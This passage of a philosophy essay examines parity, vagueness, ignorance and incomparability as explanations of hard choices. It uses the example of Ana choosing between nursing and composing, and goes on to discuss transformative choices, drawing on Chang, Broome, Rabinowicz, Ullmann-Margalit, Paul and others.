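Joshua Gert proposed in 2004 that we can understand parity in terms of rational preferences. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, places the idea in a tradition that goes back at least to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1889 that calling one good better than another means that it is correct to prefer it. Gert added a distinction between preferences that are rationally required and those that are merely permissible. S+ is better than S if Ana is rationally required to prefer it. Two lives are equally good if she is rationally required to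 be indifferent between them. They are on a par if she may rationally prefer either. Two people with the same information and standards could then choose differently between S and M without either making a mistake.

"Prefer" cannot mean "judge to be better" here, or the definition would be circular. Rabinowicz takes a preference to be a disposition to choose. He also defines incomparability, which Gert had not discussed. On his definition, two things are incomparable if it is irrational to prefer either one and irrational to be indifferent. His most promising example is a parent who must choose which of her children to save, though he wonders whether morality, rather than rationality, rules out a preference there. So defined, S and M are not incomparable, since it would hardly be irrational for Ana to prefer music. But many philosophers who call such lives incomparable would agree that she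 may prefer either, so the definition doesn't by itself refute them.

Gert modeled the idea by giving each option a range of permissible strengths of preference. One option is better than another only if the weakest permissible preference for it is stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the other. New scores for Ana's lives show a problem with this model. Care is here called service, and music is called creation. The weight of service, *w*, runs from 0.4 to 0.6, as in the example of incomplete preferences, and creation gets the rest. But now Ana may rationally adopt any weight in the range. S, for example, scores 8 on service and 3 on creation, so its total is 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 5*w*.

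| Life | Service, creation | Total | Total at *w* = 0.4 | Total at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 8, 3 | 3 + 5*w* | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| S+ | 9, 3 | 3 + 6*w* | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| M | 3, 8 | 8 − 5*w* | 6.0 | 5.0 |

As before, S+ beats S at every weight, while M beats both at 0.4 and loses to both at 0.6. But if we treat the totals as strengths of preference, Gert's rule cannot rank S+ above S, because the range for S+ (5.4 to 6.6) overlaps the range for S (5 to 6). The rule allows Ana to value S at 6 and S+ at 5.4, which she could do only by giving service a weight of 0.6 when she evaluates S and 0.4 when she evaluates S+.

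Rabinowicz avoids this by comparing whole orderings. An ordering ranks all the options, and one option is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ordering. Ana's weights permit three orderings, ignoring ties. The order is M, S+, S below about 0.45, S+, M, S between there and 0.5, and S+, S, M above 0.5. S+ ranks above S in all three, so it is better than S. M ranks above S in some and below it in others, and the same is true of M and S+, so M is on a par with both. Gert also required that anything better than one of two options on a par be better than the other, which Rabinowicz rejects as far too strong. S+ is better than S but not better than M, so the requirement would exclude the kind of case that parity was meant to describe.

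The model also shows how much improvement would settle the comparison. With its creation score held at 3, a nursing life is on a par with M if its service score is between about 6.3 and 10.5. At every permissible weight, it is better than M above that interval and worse below it. The size of the interval depends on the range of permissible weights. If 0.5 were the only permissible weight, S and M would both score 5.5 and be equally good, and S+ would beat M with a score of 6. The model assumes the range of weights without explaining why reason permits these weights and no others. The same numbers would also fit a single correct weight that is unknown or vague, so the arithmetic cannot show that reason permits every weight in the range.

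Rabinowicz later accepted that his model was open to several objections. The model treated a preference as a single attitude towards a pair of things. In *Value relations revisited* (2012), he keeps the general approach but treats a preference as a difference between how strongly a person favours each of the two things.

Chang is sympathetic to these models, and calls Rabinowicz's the most detailed that makes room for parity, but she regards her own account as more general. Gert and Rabinowicz start from the contested theory that being better consists in being what one ought to prefer. Someone who thinks instead that Ana ought to prefer S+ *because* it is better could still agree that it is rational to prefer either of two things on a par, but as a consequence of parity and not as its definition. Chang's table is neutral between these views because it describes only the difference between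 the options, not attitudes toward them. For the same reason, it is much less informative about what Ana may do.

If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, Ana could settle on 0.42, choose music and have nothing left to explain. Chang disagrees in *The Possibility of Parity*, arguing that adopting a weighting arbitrarily is not an appropriate way to resolve a hard case, because one can still ask which weighting, if any, one ought to adopt.

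## Rival explanations of why neither option is better

Gert and Rabinowicz assume that Ana may rationally give service any weight *w* from 0.4 to 0.6, but her numbers fit other assumptions too. Perhaps one weight is right and Ana does not know which. Perhaps nothing determines which weight is right, just as nothing determines exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Or perhaps no weight is right, and one life is better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. S scores higher at some weights and M at others, so on this last assumption nobody can compare them.

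These are the explanations from ignorance, vagueness and incomparability. They differ over what is true of Ana's two lives.

| Explanation | "S is better than M" | "S is better than M, worse, or equally good" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | True or false, but Ana cannot tell which | True |
| Vagueness | Neither definitely true nor definitely false | Definitely true |
| Incomparability | False | False |
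| Parity | False | False |

Anyone who favours ignorance or vagueness has to correct what Ana says. S is neither better nor worse than M only if the weight *w* is exactly 0.5, and S+ is not better than M only if *w* is about 0.45 or less. No single weight meets both conditions, so the premises of the small-improvement argument cannot all be true. Ana can say only that she cannot tell which life is better, if the explanation is ignorance, or that neither is definitely better, if it is vagueness.

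### Ignorance

Donald Regan defended full comparability in 1997. Andersson and Herlitz cite him in their introduction to *Value Incommensurability* (2022) for the view that ignorance may explain some alleged cases of parity and incomparability. Ana has learned what she can about both lives, but on this view she may still not know how much service matters compared with creation in a good life for her.

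Suppose Ana thinks every weight in the range is equally likely to be the right one. S and M then have the same expected total, 5.5, while S+ has 6, and the chance that S+ is better than M is nearly three in four. On this view, a better-staffed ward ought to make her lean towards nursing, even though she would still be unsure, but it doesn't. A defender of full comparability could reply that she ought to lean, or that she has no definite probabilities for the weights. But the second reply places the gap in her beliefs where others place it in the values, which is not obviously an improvement.

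Chang's replies in *Hard Choices* are more general. She argues that people have authority over some comparisons. Your judgment settles, within a margin of error, which of two desserts tastes better to you right now. The small-improvement argument can succeed for desserts, with whipped cream as the improvement, even though you have all the information, so ignorance cannot be the explanation. Chang thinks the same is true of some weightier choices, such as one between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

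Ana has no such authority over which life is better for her, and she could be wrong about it. Chang's examples therefore show at most that some hard cases do not come from ignorance. Chang hopes to extend this result to the other hard cases, so that how the options relate would explain all of them. That is a reason to prefer a uniform theory, but a weak one, because people might easily be unable to decide for several different reasons.

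Her other reply is that we do not need knowledge to decide what to do. If you wonder on the way to work whether you turned off the kitchen lights, you may be confident enough to keep walking. Chang calls this practical certainty. You would need far more confidence to keep walking if you wondered whether you had left your baby in a parked car, because the stakes are higher. She holds that people can, in some cases, be practically certain that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. But she acknowledges that this certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, so it is harder for Ana, who is choosing a life, than for someone choosing a dessert.

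The ignorance explanation also requires the hidden truth to be very precise, which counts against it. In her chapter for Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Chang finds it hard to believe that for every pair of very different careers there is an exact fact, which we are "too stupid to discover", about whether one more dollar of salary would make one better than the other. Some philosophers believe that words like "bald" have hidden boundaries of this kind, and Chang allows that they may be right about baldness. She also accepts that people facing hard choices are probably ignorant of a good deal, but she claims that their ignorance is not what makes the choice hard. That claim is plausible for Ana, who would not know what to do with the missing number if someone told her it without an explanation, though an explanation might change her mind.

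### Vagueness

John Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that hard cases are borderline cases, a view he first defended in 1997. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, those near the purple end are definitely not, and those in between are neither definitely redder nor definitely not redder. Broome calls this *soft* incommensurateness. It would be *hard* if some colour in the middle were definitely not redder than the orange, definitely not less red, and definitely not equally red. Incomparability and parity both require hard incommensurateness, and Broome denies that betterness has it.

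He relies on supervaluation, a standard account of vagueness that Kit Fine set out in 1975. A *sharpening* is one acceptable way of making a vague word precise, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. In Ana's case, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is a sharpening of "a better life for her". S+ is definitely better than S because it is better at every weight. S is better than M on only some sharpenings. At every weight, S is either better than M, worse than M or equally good, so it is definitely true that one of these relations holds, although no particular one definitely does.

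#### The collapsing principle

Broome's original argument was that hard zones and vagueness cannot exist together. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, sets it out with a philosophy job and a series of banking jobs paying from $10,000 to $1 million a year. With the long row of nursing lives, each offering one more minute per patient than the last, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some lives in the row are definitely neither better than M, nor worse, nor equally good. These lives form a hard zone.
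2. The zone has vague edges, since it is implausible that exactly one extra minute takes a life out of it.
3. So there is a life E near the upper edge for which it is indeterminate whether E is in the zone or better than M.
4. Either way, E is not worse than M. It is therefore false that M is better than E, but not false that E is better than M.
5. If it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then it is true that *x* is better than *y*.
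6. Therefore E is better than M, which contradicts line 3.

Line 5 is the *collapsing principle*, which Broome meant to hold for every comparative, including "redder" and "larger". It is appealing because E has an advantage over M that M does not have over E, and we would expect that to make E better. If the principle is true, we have to give up line 1 or line 2. Hardly anyone wants to say that "better" has sharp boundaries, so Broome gives up the zone.

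Erik Carlson attacked the principle in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). Suppose Alf and Beth match in every philosophical ability, but Alf has slightly more rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill helps to make someone a good philosopher. Beth is clearly not a better philosopher than Alf, but it seems indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth, which the principle does not allow. Broome replied that the example assumes the kind of indeterminacy that is in dispute. His reply is fair, but it does not settle the question, because a reader who finds the example coherent has as much reason to doubt the principle as to doubt the example.

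Elson found a counterexample that does not depend on a doubtful standard. Call one set of men "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A contains ten tall men, set B contains ten tall men and an eleventh who is borderline tall, and set C contains eleven tall men. A is not settaller than B, and it is not false that B is settaller than A, so by the principle B is settaller than A. This can be true only if B's eleventh man is tall. By the same reasoning, C is settaller than B, which can be true only if B's eleventh man is not tall. The principle therefore leads to a contradiction if even one man is borderline tall.

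Broome now accepts that Elson has refuted the principle as a universal truth. But he says that Elson's example depends on an exceptional, contrived property, that he knows of no natural ones like it, and that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) proposed a weaker version to avoid the common counterexamples. It requires only that E be better than M or equally good. This would still rule out a hard zone, but Broome does not adopt it because he sees no reason to accept it independent of the stronger principle. He is surely right, because the original idea was that an advantage makes a thing better, and the weaker version does not express that.

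Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, had already questioned whether vagueness rules out the alternatives, and he showed how to add it to a model that allows several kinds of incommensurability. In Ana's case, it could be definite that reason permits weights near 0.5 but indeterminate whether it permits exactly 0.4. The range of permitted weights would then have blurred ends, but S and M would still be definitely on a par.

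#### Ana changes course

Broome now puts more weight on a puzzle about successive choices. In his version of Sartre's story, the student first chooses to stay with his mother rather than take a fairly safe route to Britain. By the next day that route has closed, and he chooses a more dangerous route over staying. Neither choice looks wrong on its own, but he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.

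Ana could do the same by turning down S+ for M and later leaving M for S. Turning down S+ was a mistake if *w* is above 0.45, and leaving M was a mistake if *w* is below 0.5. Every weight in the range meets at least one of these conditions, so if the case is one of vagueness, she has definitely made a mistake, although there may be no definite answer as to which choice it was. Broome counts this as a strong point in favour of his view. He examines several explanations of the student's error that assume the zone is hard, and finds that on each the student may have done nothing wrong.

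Broome connects this with *gradation*. As the route to Britain becomes more dangerous, the student should be less inclined to take it. Vagueness explains this, because there are fewer sharpenings on which the more dangerous route is better than staying. Likewise, S is better than M over half of Ana's range, and S+ is better than M over nearly three-quarters. In a hard zone, by contrast, S and S+ have the same standing in relation to M. But someone who accepts Rabinowicz's model can count permissible weights instead of sharpenings, and Broome allows that gradation might have another source, given further assumptions.

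Chang thinks an explanation of hard cases *should* allow Ana's sequence of choices. She calls the loss "normative leakage" and regards the freedom to incur it as part of what hard cases contribute to human life. She imagines a world where one option is always at least as good as the other and everyone can see which. Reasons would settle every decision there, including when to toss a coin, and people would have nothing to determine for themselves. In our world, a person may change direction and lose something by it without having made a rational mistake.

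The two philosophers are closer here than they seem. Broome does not think that staying on the first day forbids the student to leave on the second, and he thinks someone who regrets a difficult choice may reverse it at some loss. He insists only that there is a mistake somewhere in the whole history. This claim is hard to test by intuition, because a composer who goes back to a badly staffed ward after ten years has usually learned something about composing or about herself, and everyone agrees that new information can justify a change of course.

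#### Settling the matter by decree

Chang's other objection is that we can settle borderline cases by decree but not hard cases. If a man is borderline bald, we may stipulate that he counts as bald, and no question remains about whether he is. But if a teacher who cannot rank two very different finger paintings declares Timmy's more beautiful than Tommy's, Chang thinks the question of how they compare is as open as before. She calls what is left over "resolutional remainder". If Ana's difficulty were vagueness, she could settle it by stipulating that service weighs 0.55.

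Defenders of vagueness have tried to explain the remainder. Robert Williams suggested that a stipulation makes us uneasy because we know that equally competent people might make a different one. Others, including Cristian Constantinescu, have pointed to the anxiety and regret that go with high stakes. Chang replies that she is not describing a feeling. Hardly anything is at stake with the paintings, and a confident teacher who doesn't care about them leaves the question just as open as an anxious one does.

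Constantinescu also suggested that vague evaluative words may behave differently from words like "bald", so that nobody can settle the question by stipulation. Chang answers that he would have to explain the difference, and that vagueness would then not help explain what is hard about the choice. Her first point is stronger than her second. Much more depends on whether "better" applies than on whether "bald" does. It may be vague whether a patient with almost no brain function is dead, and adopting a definition of death would not settle how a hospital ought to treat her. Ana could similarly decide what she will mean by "a better life for me" and still wonder what to do. This does not show that her case is one of vagueness, but it does make resolutional remainder a less reliable sign that it is not.

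### Incomparability

Raz used the small-improvement argument to establish incomparability, but he also had a more specific argument, which Andersson and Herlitz summarise. He argued that some relationships depend partly on a refusal to compare. Exchanging time with one's spouse for money has a symbolic meaning, and someone who treats the two as exchangeable lacks part of what makes the relationship what it is. This argument does not apply to Ana, who is willing to compare nursing with music.

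Elizabeth Anderson, who shares Raz's view, gave conditions for incomparability that fit Ana better. The two goods meet a standard in very different ways, neither meets it far better in its own way than the other does, and neither way is categorically superior. These conditions are almost the same as Chang's sufficient condition for parity, that two things are very different and yet in the same neighbourhood of value, so agreeing on them does little to settle whether Ana's options are incomparable or on a par. Raz regarded careers as a clarinettist and as a lawyer as incomparable, and Chang asks why anyone should think so if the two are in the same neighbourhood. Raz could answer that placing them in one neighbourhood already compares them.

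On Raz's account, reasons determine which options are eligible, and the will selects among them. *Hard Choices* reports his example of a choice between a pear and a banana for dessert, where the two are incomparable and you want the pear. Raz denied that wanting the pear is a reason that bears on how the fruits compare, but held that it can make taking the pear rational. Ana could likewise choose music because she wants to, with good reasons for it and no decisive reason against it.

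Chang has three arguments against explaining hard choices as choices between incomparable options. They all assume that a person can make a hard choice rationally, which she regards as relatively uncontroversial. One begins from the fact that people sometimes conclude, at the end of a hard choice, that they have most reason to take one option, which they could not rationally do if the options were incomparable. Suppose you compare two fruits and then appeal to your wanting the pear. If that desire matters to the choice, it should have counted in the comparison, and you are now counting it twice. If it does not matter, you have changed the question by bringing it in.

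A defender of Raz can say that the will's role is to select an option, and that a person can select one without having to conclude that it was better supported. People who say they had most reason to do what they did may be describing the choice in hindsight. Chang must also be careful with the complaint about changing the question, because she holds that a person can add a reason, by committing to an option, after the comparison is over.

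She also argues that each relation between options should have its own fitting response. We choose the better option, and between equals we *pick*, for instance by tossing a coin. Between incomparable options we can only *plump*, which Chang describes as selecting one without exercising rational agency. She thinks Sartre's student plumps, since on Sartre's view he has no reasons or values to go by until he chooses. Choosing a career does not seem to be like that, so careers are probably not incomparable. But Chang finds this set of matching responses attractive and has not proved it. Raz can reject the claim about incomparable options, since on his view a person who selects one of several eligible options has responded to reasons in setting aside the ineligible ones.

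Finally, Chang asks what could make a choice between incomparable options rational, if not how the options or the reasons for them compare. She thinks it is not enough that the chosen option is not worse than any alternative, because this can be true in two different situations. Sometimes "not worse" is a conclusion of practical reasoning, as when two things are equally good. But an option may also be "not worse" only because practical reasoning reached no conclusion, and in that case being "not worse" is no reason to choose it.

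The economist Amartya Sen's standard of *maximality* gives the defender a better answer than this suggests. An option is maximal if no available alternative is better. If Ana is offered S, S+ and M together, she should reject S, because S+ is better, and may then take either S+ or M. She therefore has a reason to rule out S even if S+ and M are incomparable, which is close to what Raz means by eligibility. Chang denies that maximality is enough for a rational choice. Andersson and Herlitz think it may be enough in some situations and not in others, and say that the question deserves more attention.

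### How far the dispute is settled

Andersson and Herlitz take no side, and their volume opens with Broome's chapter in favour of vagueness, followed by Chang's against it. Philosophers also disagree about how popular the vagueness view is. Elson wrote in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* in 2017 that it had not proven popular. Five years later, Chang wrote that most of those working on the subject favoured indeterminacy, and vagueness in particular. Opinion may have changed in those years, or Elson and Chang may have counted different people.

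The dispute over the collapsing principle is nearly settled, since Broome has withdrawn his claim that it is universally true. The vagueness view can still be held without the principle. Elson, who refuted the principle, accepts the view and argues that vagueness alone can explain most of the puzzling features of hard cases. But without the principle there is no quick proof that parity and incomparability are impossible, so the argument has to be about which theory best fits the way people choose, and the evidence on that question is mostly intuition about examples.

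Chang remarks that defenders of vagueness are almost defenders of parity. Both think very different careers can be compared, and both doubt that there is always a hidden fact about which is better. She also does not deny that some hard cases contain vagueness. The two accounts can therefore be true of different choices, or of different parts of the same choice. For example, Ana's possible lives might be on a par, while it is vague how much better a ward would have to be for nursing to be the better option.

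The best arguments against ignorance as the explanation start from choices about desserts and headaches, where the person choosing is the authority, so they don't rule it out as easily in Ana's case. Nothing in her present experience would disprove the claim that there is a right way to weigh her ideals and that thirty more years of living would teach it to her.

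## Comparing selves that would judge by different standards

A person can try the lemon sorbet and the pie and judge both with the same palate, because eating them does not change what she finds tasty. But forty years on a ward would probably change Ana's view of what a good life contains, and so would forty years of composing. As a nurse she would rank S above M, and as a composer she would do the reverse. So if we ask how good each life would be *for Ana*, we have to say whose view of a good life we mean.

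Some choices between places raise the same difficulty. A weekend in Lisbon or Oslo leaves a traveller's values much as they were, but emigrating may change them. Research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi, described in Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I*, suggests that emigrants' values shift to fit the society they have joined.

### Two judges

Suppose the nurse would come to give service a weight of 0.6 and the composer a weight of 0.4, the two ends of the range in the model of permissible preferences. The nurse would then rank S+ first (6.6), S second (6.0) and M last (5.0). The composer would rank M first (6.0), S+ second (5.4) and S last (5.0).

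Both women rank S+ above S, and they disagree about the other comparisons. Someone who accepted only what they agree on would make exactly Ana's three judgments, although neither woman finds any of the comparisons hard. The pattern behind the small-improvement argument can therefore come from a disagreement between two judges with complete rankings.

The disagreement also suggests an argument that neither life is better:

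1. One life is better for Ana than another only if it is better by a standard that has authority over her.
2. The nurse's standard puts S first, and the composer's puts M first.
3. Neither woman is confused or misinformed, so neither standard has more authority than the other.
4. Ana's present standard ranks neither life above the other.
5. Therefore neither life is better for Ana.

Even if we accept the conclusion, we don't yet know whether the lives are on a par, because that depends on what a standard is. If it is an opinion about how good the lives are, one of two well-informed women who disagree can still be wrong, so line 3 is too quick and ignorance remains a possible explanation. If a standard instead *makes* a life good for the person who holds it, then S is better for the nurse and M is better for the composer. These claims don't conflict, just as you may like sorbet while your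 friend likes pie. The covering consideration changes with the judge, so there is no single comparison in which S and M could be on a par.

Parity requires one covering consideration that allows both rankings. Ana may well have one. She may think a good life for her could reasonably give service any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and that each later self will have settled on one of those weights. Her lives would then be on a par by Rabinowicz's definition because of the range of weights she may adopt now, not because of what she would later think. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) holds that two incompatible rankings can both be rational if the options are on a par. She grants that someone who doesn't believe in parity could treat the rankings as two sharpenings of something indeterminate.

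The disagreement supports incomparability even less, since both women compare the lives with confidence. To conclude that the lives are incomparable, one would also have to claim that no standard could cover both of their outlooks.

Scoring each life by the standard of the woman who would live it assumes that a point means the same to both women. S and M then both get 6.0, which makes them equally good, and S+ beats M with 6.6, contrary to Ana's judgment. But the composer could double all her scores without changing any of her preferences, and M would then easily beat both S and S+.

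### Being glad afterwards

One might advise Ana to choose the life she will be glad to have chosen. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to turn into the "boring type" his friends had become as parents. He eventually had a child and became boring, just as he had feared, but he was happy and seems to have approved of the change. Ullmann-Margalit responded to the question of whether he had chosen rightly by asking, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

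A standard is *self-endorsing* if a person who acquires it by taking an option will then rank that option first by that standard. The father's standard is self-endorsing, and so are those of Ana's two later selves. Ana would approve of whichever life she chose, so her later approval cannot decide between them. Later approval is also not always good evidence that a choice was good. A cult recruit may be glad that he joined, and we put that down to what the cult did to him.

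If the composer would wish she had stayed on the ward, while the nurse would have no regrets, Ana would have a good reason to choose S. But the advice doesn't help her, because each self would approve of her own life. The same difficulty could arise for extrapolated volition if an extrapolation could produce more than one self that approves of itself.

### Big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works well for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or the universe at large. The smallest decisions include taking one of several identical sweets from a bowl, when no reason favours any of them. The largest are the personal decisions she called *opting*. Her earlier essay *Opting* (1984/85) gives such decisions four features. The choice is likely to transform the person's beliefs and desires. It is irreversible, or reversible only with prohibitive difficulty.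 The person knows both of these things when choosing. The rejected option keeps a "shadow presence" in the person's life, as a possible yardstick for how well it has gone. One of her examples, a person with the talent to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician, closely resembles Ana's case.

People also make such changes without opting. If Ana felt compelled to compose and came to see her years on the ward as wrong, Ullmann-Margalit would say that she was converting. If she took on one more commission each year and noticed at fifty that she had stopped nursing, she would be drifting. (Chang uses "drifting" differently, for taking an option that is on a par with another without committing to it.)

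On a standard account, a rational choice is the one that best satisfies a person's desires, given beliefs based on good evidence. Ullmann-Margalit called these beliefs and desires the person's *rationality base*. Ordinary learning leaves most of it in place. If Ana hears that a hospital is closing, she can use decision theory to work out how the news should change her other beliefs. Opting, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, changes the way a person assigns value. Ullmann-Margalit compared this change to a gestalt switch, as when a picture of a vase turns into two faces. The person has to choose using her present rationality base but will live with the result under a different one. Ullmann-Margalit concluded in 2006 that the person can only make a leap of faith.

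In her earlier essay, she makes the more practical suggestion of breaking the big step into small, reversible ones. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic can teach for a term in a foreign country before moving there. Ana might take a year off to compose. She would learn something, but the year would also begin to change her, and she would assess it partly as a composer. If she spent the year working in a hospice instead, she might assess it partly as a devoted nurse, so whichever trial she happened to take first could determine her choice.

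Ullmann-Margalit also argued that nobody can justify their most fundamental values with reasons, because every reason comes from within some framework of values, just as a deductive system cannot prove its own axioms. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, replies that our convictions do not form a deductive system. People become disillusioned with communism or life on a kibbutz when they dislike where it has led, judging by values they still hold, and only then question its foundations.

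This reply is especially good in Ana's case, because her two later selves would have much in common. Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, counts a change as radical if it alters several of a person's core values or some deeper feature of her psychology. If Ana went from giving service and creation roughly equal weight to giving service a weight of 0.6, that would hardly qualify. The nurse would still love music, and the composer would still think it good to sit with a frightened patient. They could discuss Ana's life and understand each other, and still disagree about which life was better.

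### Not knowing what it will be like

Ullmann-Margalit thought that people who opt cannot know what their new outlook will be. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, L. A. Paul (2015) makes a similar kind of ignorance central to her argument. She considers someone who decides whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for her. According to decision theory, she should weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the act with the highest expected value. Each outcome's value depends largely on what it is like to live through it, and Paul argues that a person who has never had a child cannot estimate this.

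Paul compares a person who has never had a child to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment. Mary knows everything science can teach about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until she sees red, she does not know what seeing it is like. Paul adds that she therefore cannot know whether she will find it joyful or frightening, or how strong the feeling will be. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way. It is *personally transformative* if it radically changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child is both for most people.

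Paul (2012), in *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?*, locates the problem in our ordinary idea that we make such choices rationally by imagining ourselves in the outcome, and does not take it to refute decision theory. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) proposes that we choose for the sake of discovery instead. On this view, a prospective parent should ask whether she wants to find out what having a child is like and who she would become, even if she would not enjoy it.

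Many people have replied that prospective parents know more than Paul allows. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) points out that some have helped to bring up younger siblings or nieces, that people deciding on a second child already have a first, and that everyone can learn from how things turned out for others. Chang adds that we can assign probabilities to what an experience may be like. She discusses Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years when an operation partly restored his sight. Before the operation, he might have given seeing a 50% chance of being thrilling, a 35% chance of being confusing and depressing, and a 10% chance of being frightening. He had felt all of these things before, so he could give each a rough value. Much of what mattered was separate from how seeing would feel. He could expect more closeness with his family and more independence,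 and he could judge their value while still blind.

Chang concludes that we can usually value such experiences at least roughly. But her comparisons are easy ones. May can know that seeing will be better than a hot poker in the eye and still not know whether to have the operation. Chang says that if two options have only rough values, we may be able to treat them as on a par. But if the values are rough because of our ignorance, one option may be better than the other.

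Chang also finds it odd to think of having a child as a way of acquiring knowledge. Paul's proposal raises a further difficulty for Ana, because she would make discoveries in either life. If she is more curious about one of them, that is a reason to choose it, but it is only one of the many reasons she has already considered. She also knows more about her options than Paul's prospective parent does, since she has done both kinds of work for years. Even if she could foresee both lives perfectly, she would learn only that she would be glad of whichever one she chose.

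### Whose preferences count

Chang thinks that ordinary theories of rational choice can also handle changing preferences. A person can choose by her present preferences after taking into account what she expects to prefer later. Someone who does not want a child may come to want one because she learns that many reluctant parents are delighted with theirs, or she may become more determined not to have one because she fears she would be miserable and deceive herself about it. Alternatively, a person can appeal to a "master" ranking, the one her ideal self would have if it knew all the relevant facts, present and future. This ranking would determine which of her successive sets of preferences is better for her.

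In some famous cases it is clear which self's preferences should prevail. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he knows that the sirens' song will drive him mad. Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who expects to grow conservative and asks his wife to make sure he still gives his land away. Parfit seems to have thought that the young man is the nobleman's real self. Chang doubts that we can say anything similar about parents, since a woman is no less herself after she has a child than before.

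Giving priority to present values can also lead to odd results. Oxford University Press's blog gives the example of a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when its owner turns eighty. Someone who loves Disney World now and considers only his present values would pay a good deal for the pass, even though he expects to care little about Disney World at eighty.

For Ana, giving priority to the present produces no answer, not even an odd one, because her present preferences do not rank S and M. Considering her future preferences does not help, since one set favors S and the other favors M. A master ranking would settle the matter, but her ideal self would have to give service some weight, and knowing all the facts would not obviously settle how much. If more than one weight is permissible, two equally well-informed ideal selves could disagree.

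### Being changed and changing oneself

Ullmann-Margalit and Paul are mainly concerned with choices that change a person through what happens afterward, which Chang calls *event-based*. The event may be an experience, a process such as military training, or a fact such as having been fired. In a *choice-based* transformation, making the choice itself changes the person. Chang's example is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone. Her decision to go may already change who she is.

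Chang understands both kinds of change as changes in a person's reasons. Once May could see, he had less reason to read Braille and new reasons to visit museums. In a choice-based transformation, the new reasons come from the person's commitment and make up what Chang calls the person's "normative character". These changes can be small. If a beach holiday and a mountain holiday are on a par and you commit to the beach, you become, to that extent, a beach person.

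If Ana thinks only of events, she will acquire the standard by which M is better after years of composing, too late to help her choose. In Chang's account, Ana can, at thirty and while considering both lives, make herself someone who favours music. She may not go on favouring it, though. After ten years alone at a desk, she might find that she cares more about the company of patients than she ever did on the ward. Chang suspects that many transformative choices are mixed, so her account has to allow for such cases.

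Chang's account cannot show that S and M are on a par either, because it starts by assuming they are. She argues for parity in transformative choices by elimination. If both options are rational, neither is better, and they are neither equally good nor incomparable, they must be on a par. But a change of judge could also leave both options looking rational. Chang objects that if rationality depended on whatever preferences a person has at the time, a person could rationally undermine all her other projects so long as she wanted to. That is a good objection to letting any preferences at all determine what is rational, but Ana's two later selves have sensible preferences.

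### Aspiring to a value

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects to treating changes like these as the result of a single decision. People usually become musicians or parents over a long time, and they learn to value music or a child through what they do along the way. Callard's example is a student in a music appreciation course who doesn't hear much in a symphony yet but senses that there is more to hear and wants to learn to hear it. Callard calls the student's reason for taking the course *proleptic*, meaning that it anticipates a value she so far grasps only in part. The student may also need motives she already has, such as wanting a good grade or the chocolate she has promised herself for staying awake.

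Callard uses this idea to answer a dilemma about self-creation. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she is only acting on who she already was. If they do not, nothing in her supports the change, and it is arbitrary. Callard replies that the later self can give the change its authority. The earlier self does the work of changing, but the later self's grasp of the value determines whether that work has gone well. The student's progress is not arbitrary, because she can get things wrong and accepts correction. She is also not just acting on her old values, because she cannot yet fully say what she is trying to value.

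This is a convincing account of how someone like Ana came to have two ideals. She may once have learned to hear what her teachers heard, and to notice when a patient was too frightened to speak. It also shows that becoming a composer need not be arbitrary. But Ana has to choose between becoming a composer and becoming a nurse, and if later selves have authority, both the composer and the nurse she could become have it. Callard thinks that people resolve deep conflicts of value gradually, by working their way into one outlook and out of the other. Ana's conflict may well end that way, but she would still need to know which outlook to work toward.

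### Wanting to want

Perhaps Ana should ask which of her two wishes she wants to guide her life. She could want one of them to do so even though she would refuse a pill that removed either. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt held that people identify with a desire when they want it to be the one that moves them, as Ana does with her urge to compose on evenings when she would rather lie on the sofa.

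Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about desires is only another desire, and asked why it should have any special authority to represent the person. If it needs the support of a still higher desire, the same question arises about that one, and so on without end. Stopping at any level seems arbitrary. Frankfurt had written that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher levels, but Watson thought this did not explain where the authority came from.

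Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), with an analogy from arithmetic. Someone who checks a sum and gets the same answer may reasonably stop, because she expects further checks to agree. Similarly, a person may stop examining her desires once she expects to find no further conflict. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it does not help Ana, who keeps getting different answers. Higher-order desires would not make her later selves agree either. The nurse would want to be moved by her wish to nurse and be glad that she wanted this, and the composer would feel the same about music. The father in Ullmann-Margalit's note had likewise changed his mind about what sort of preferences to have.

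Chang gives two reasons to doubt that general, higher-order policies determine what sort of person someone is. A person might have acquired her policies through brainwashing, so we would have to explain what makes them hers. And people often change a great deal without changing their policies. For example, an overcommitted city-dweller may move to the country and spend her evenings on a porch swing while keeping the same moral principles. Ana's policies may be equally unhelpful, since she could follow "use your talents well" in either life.

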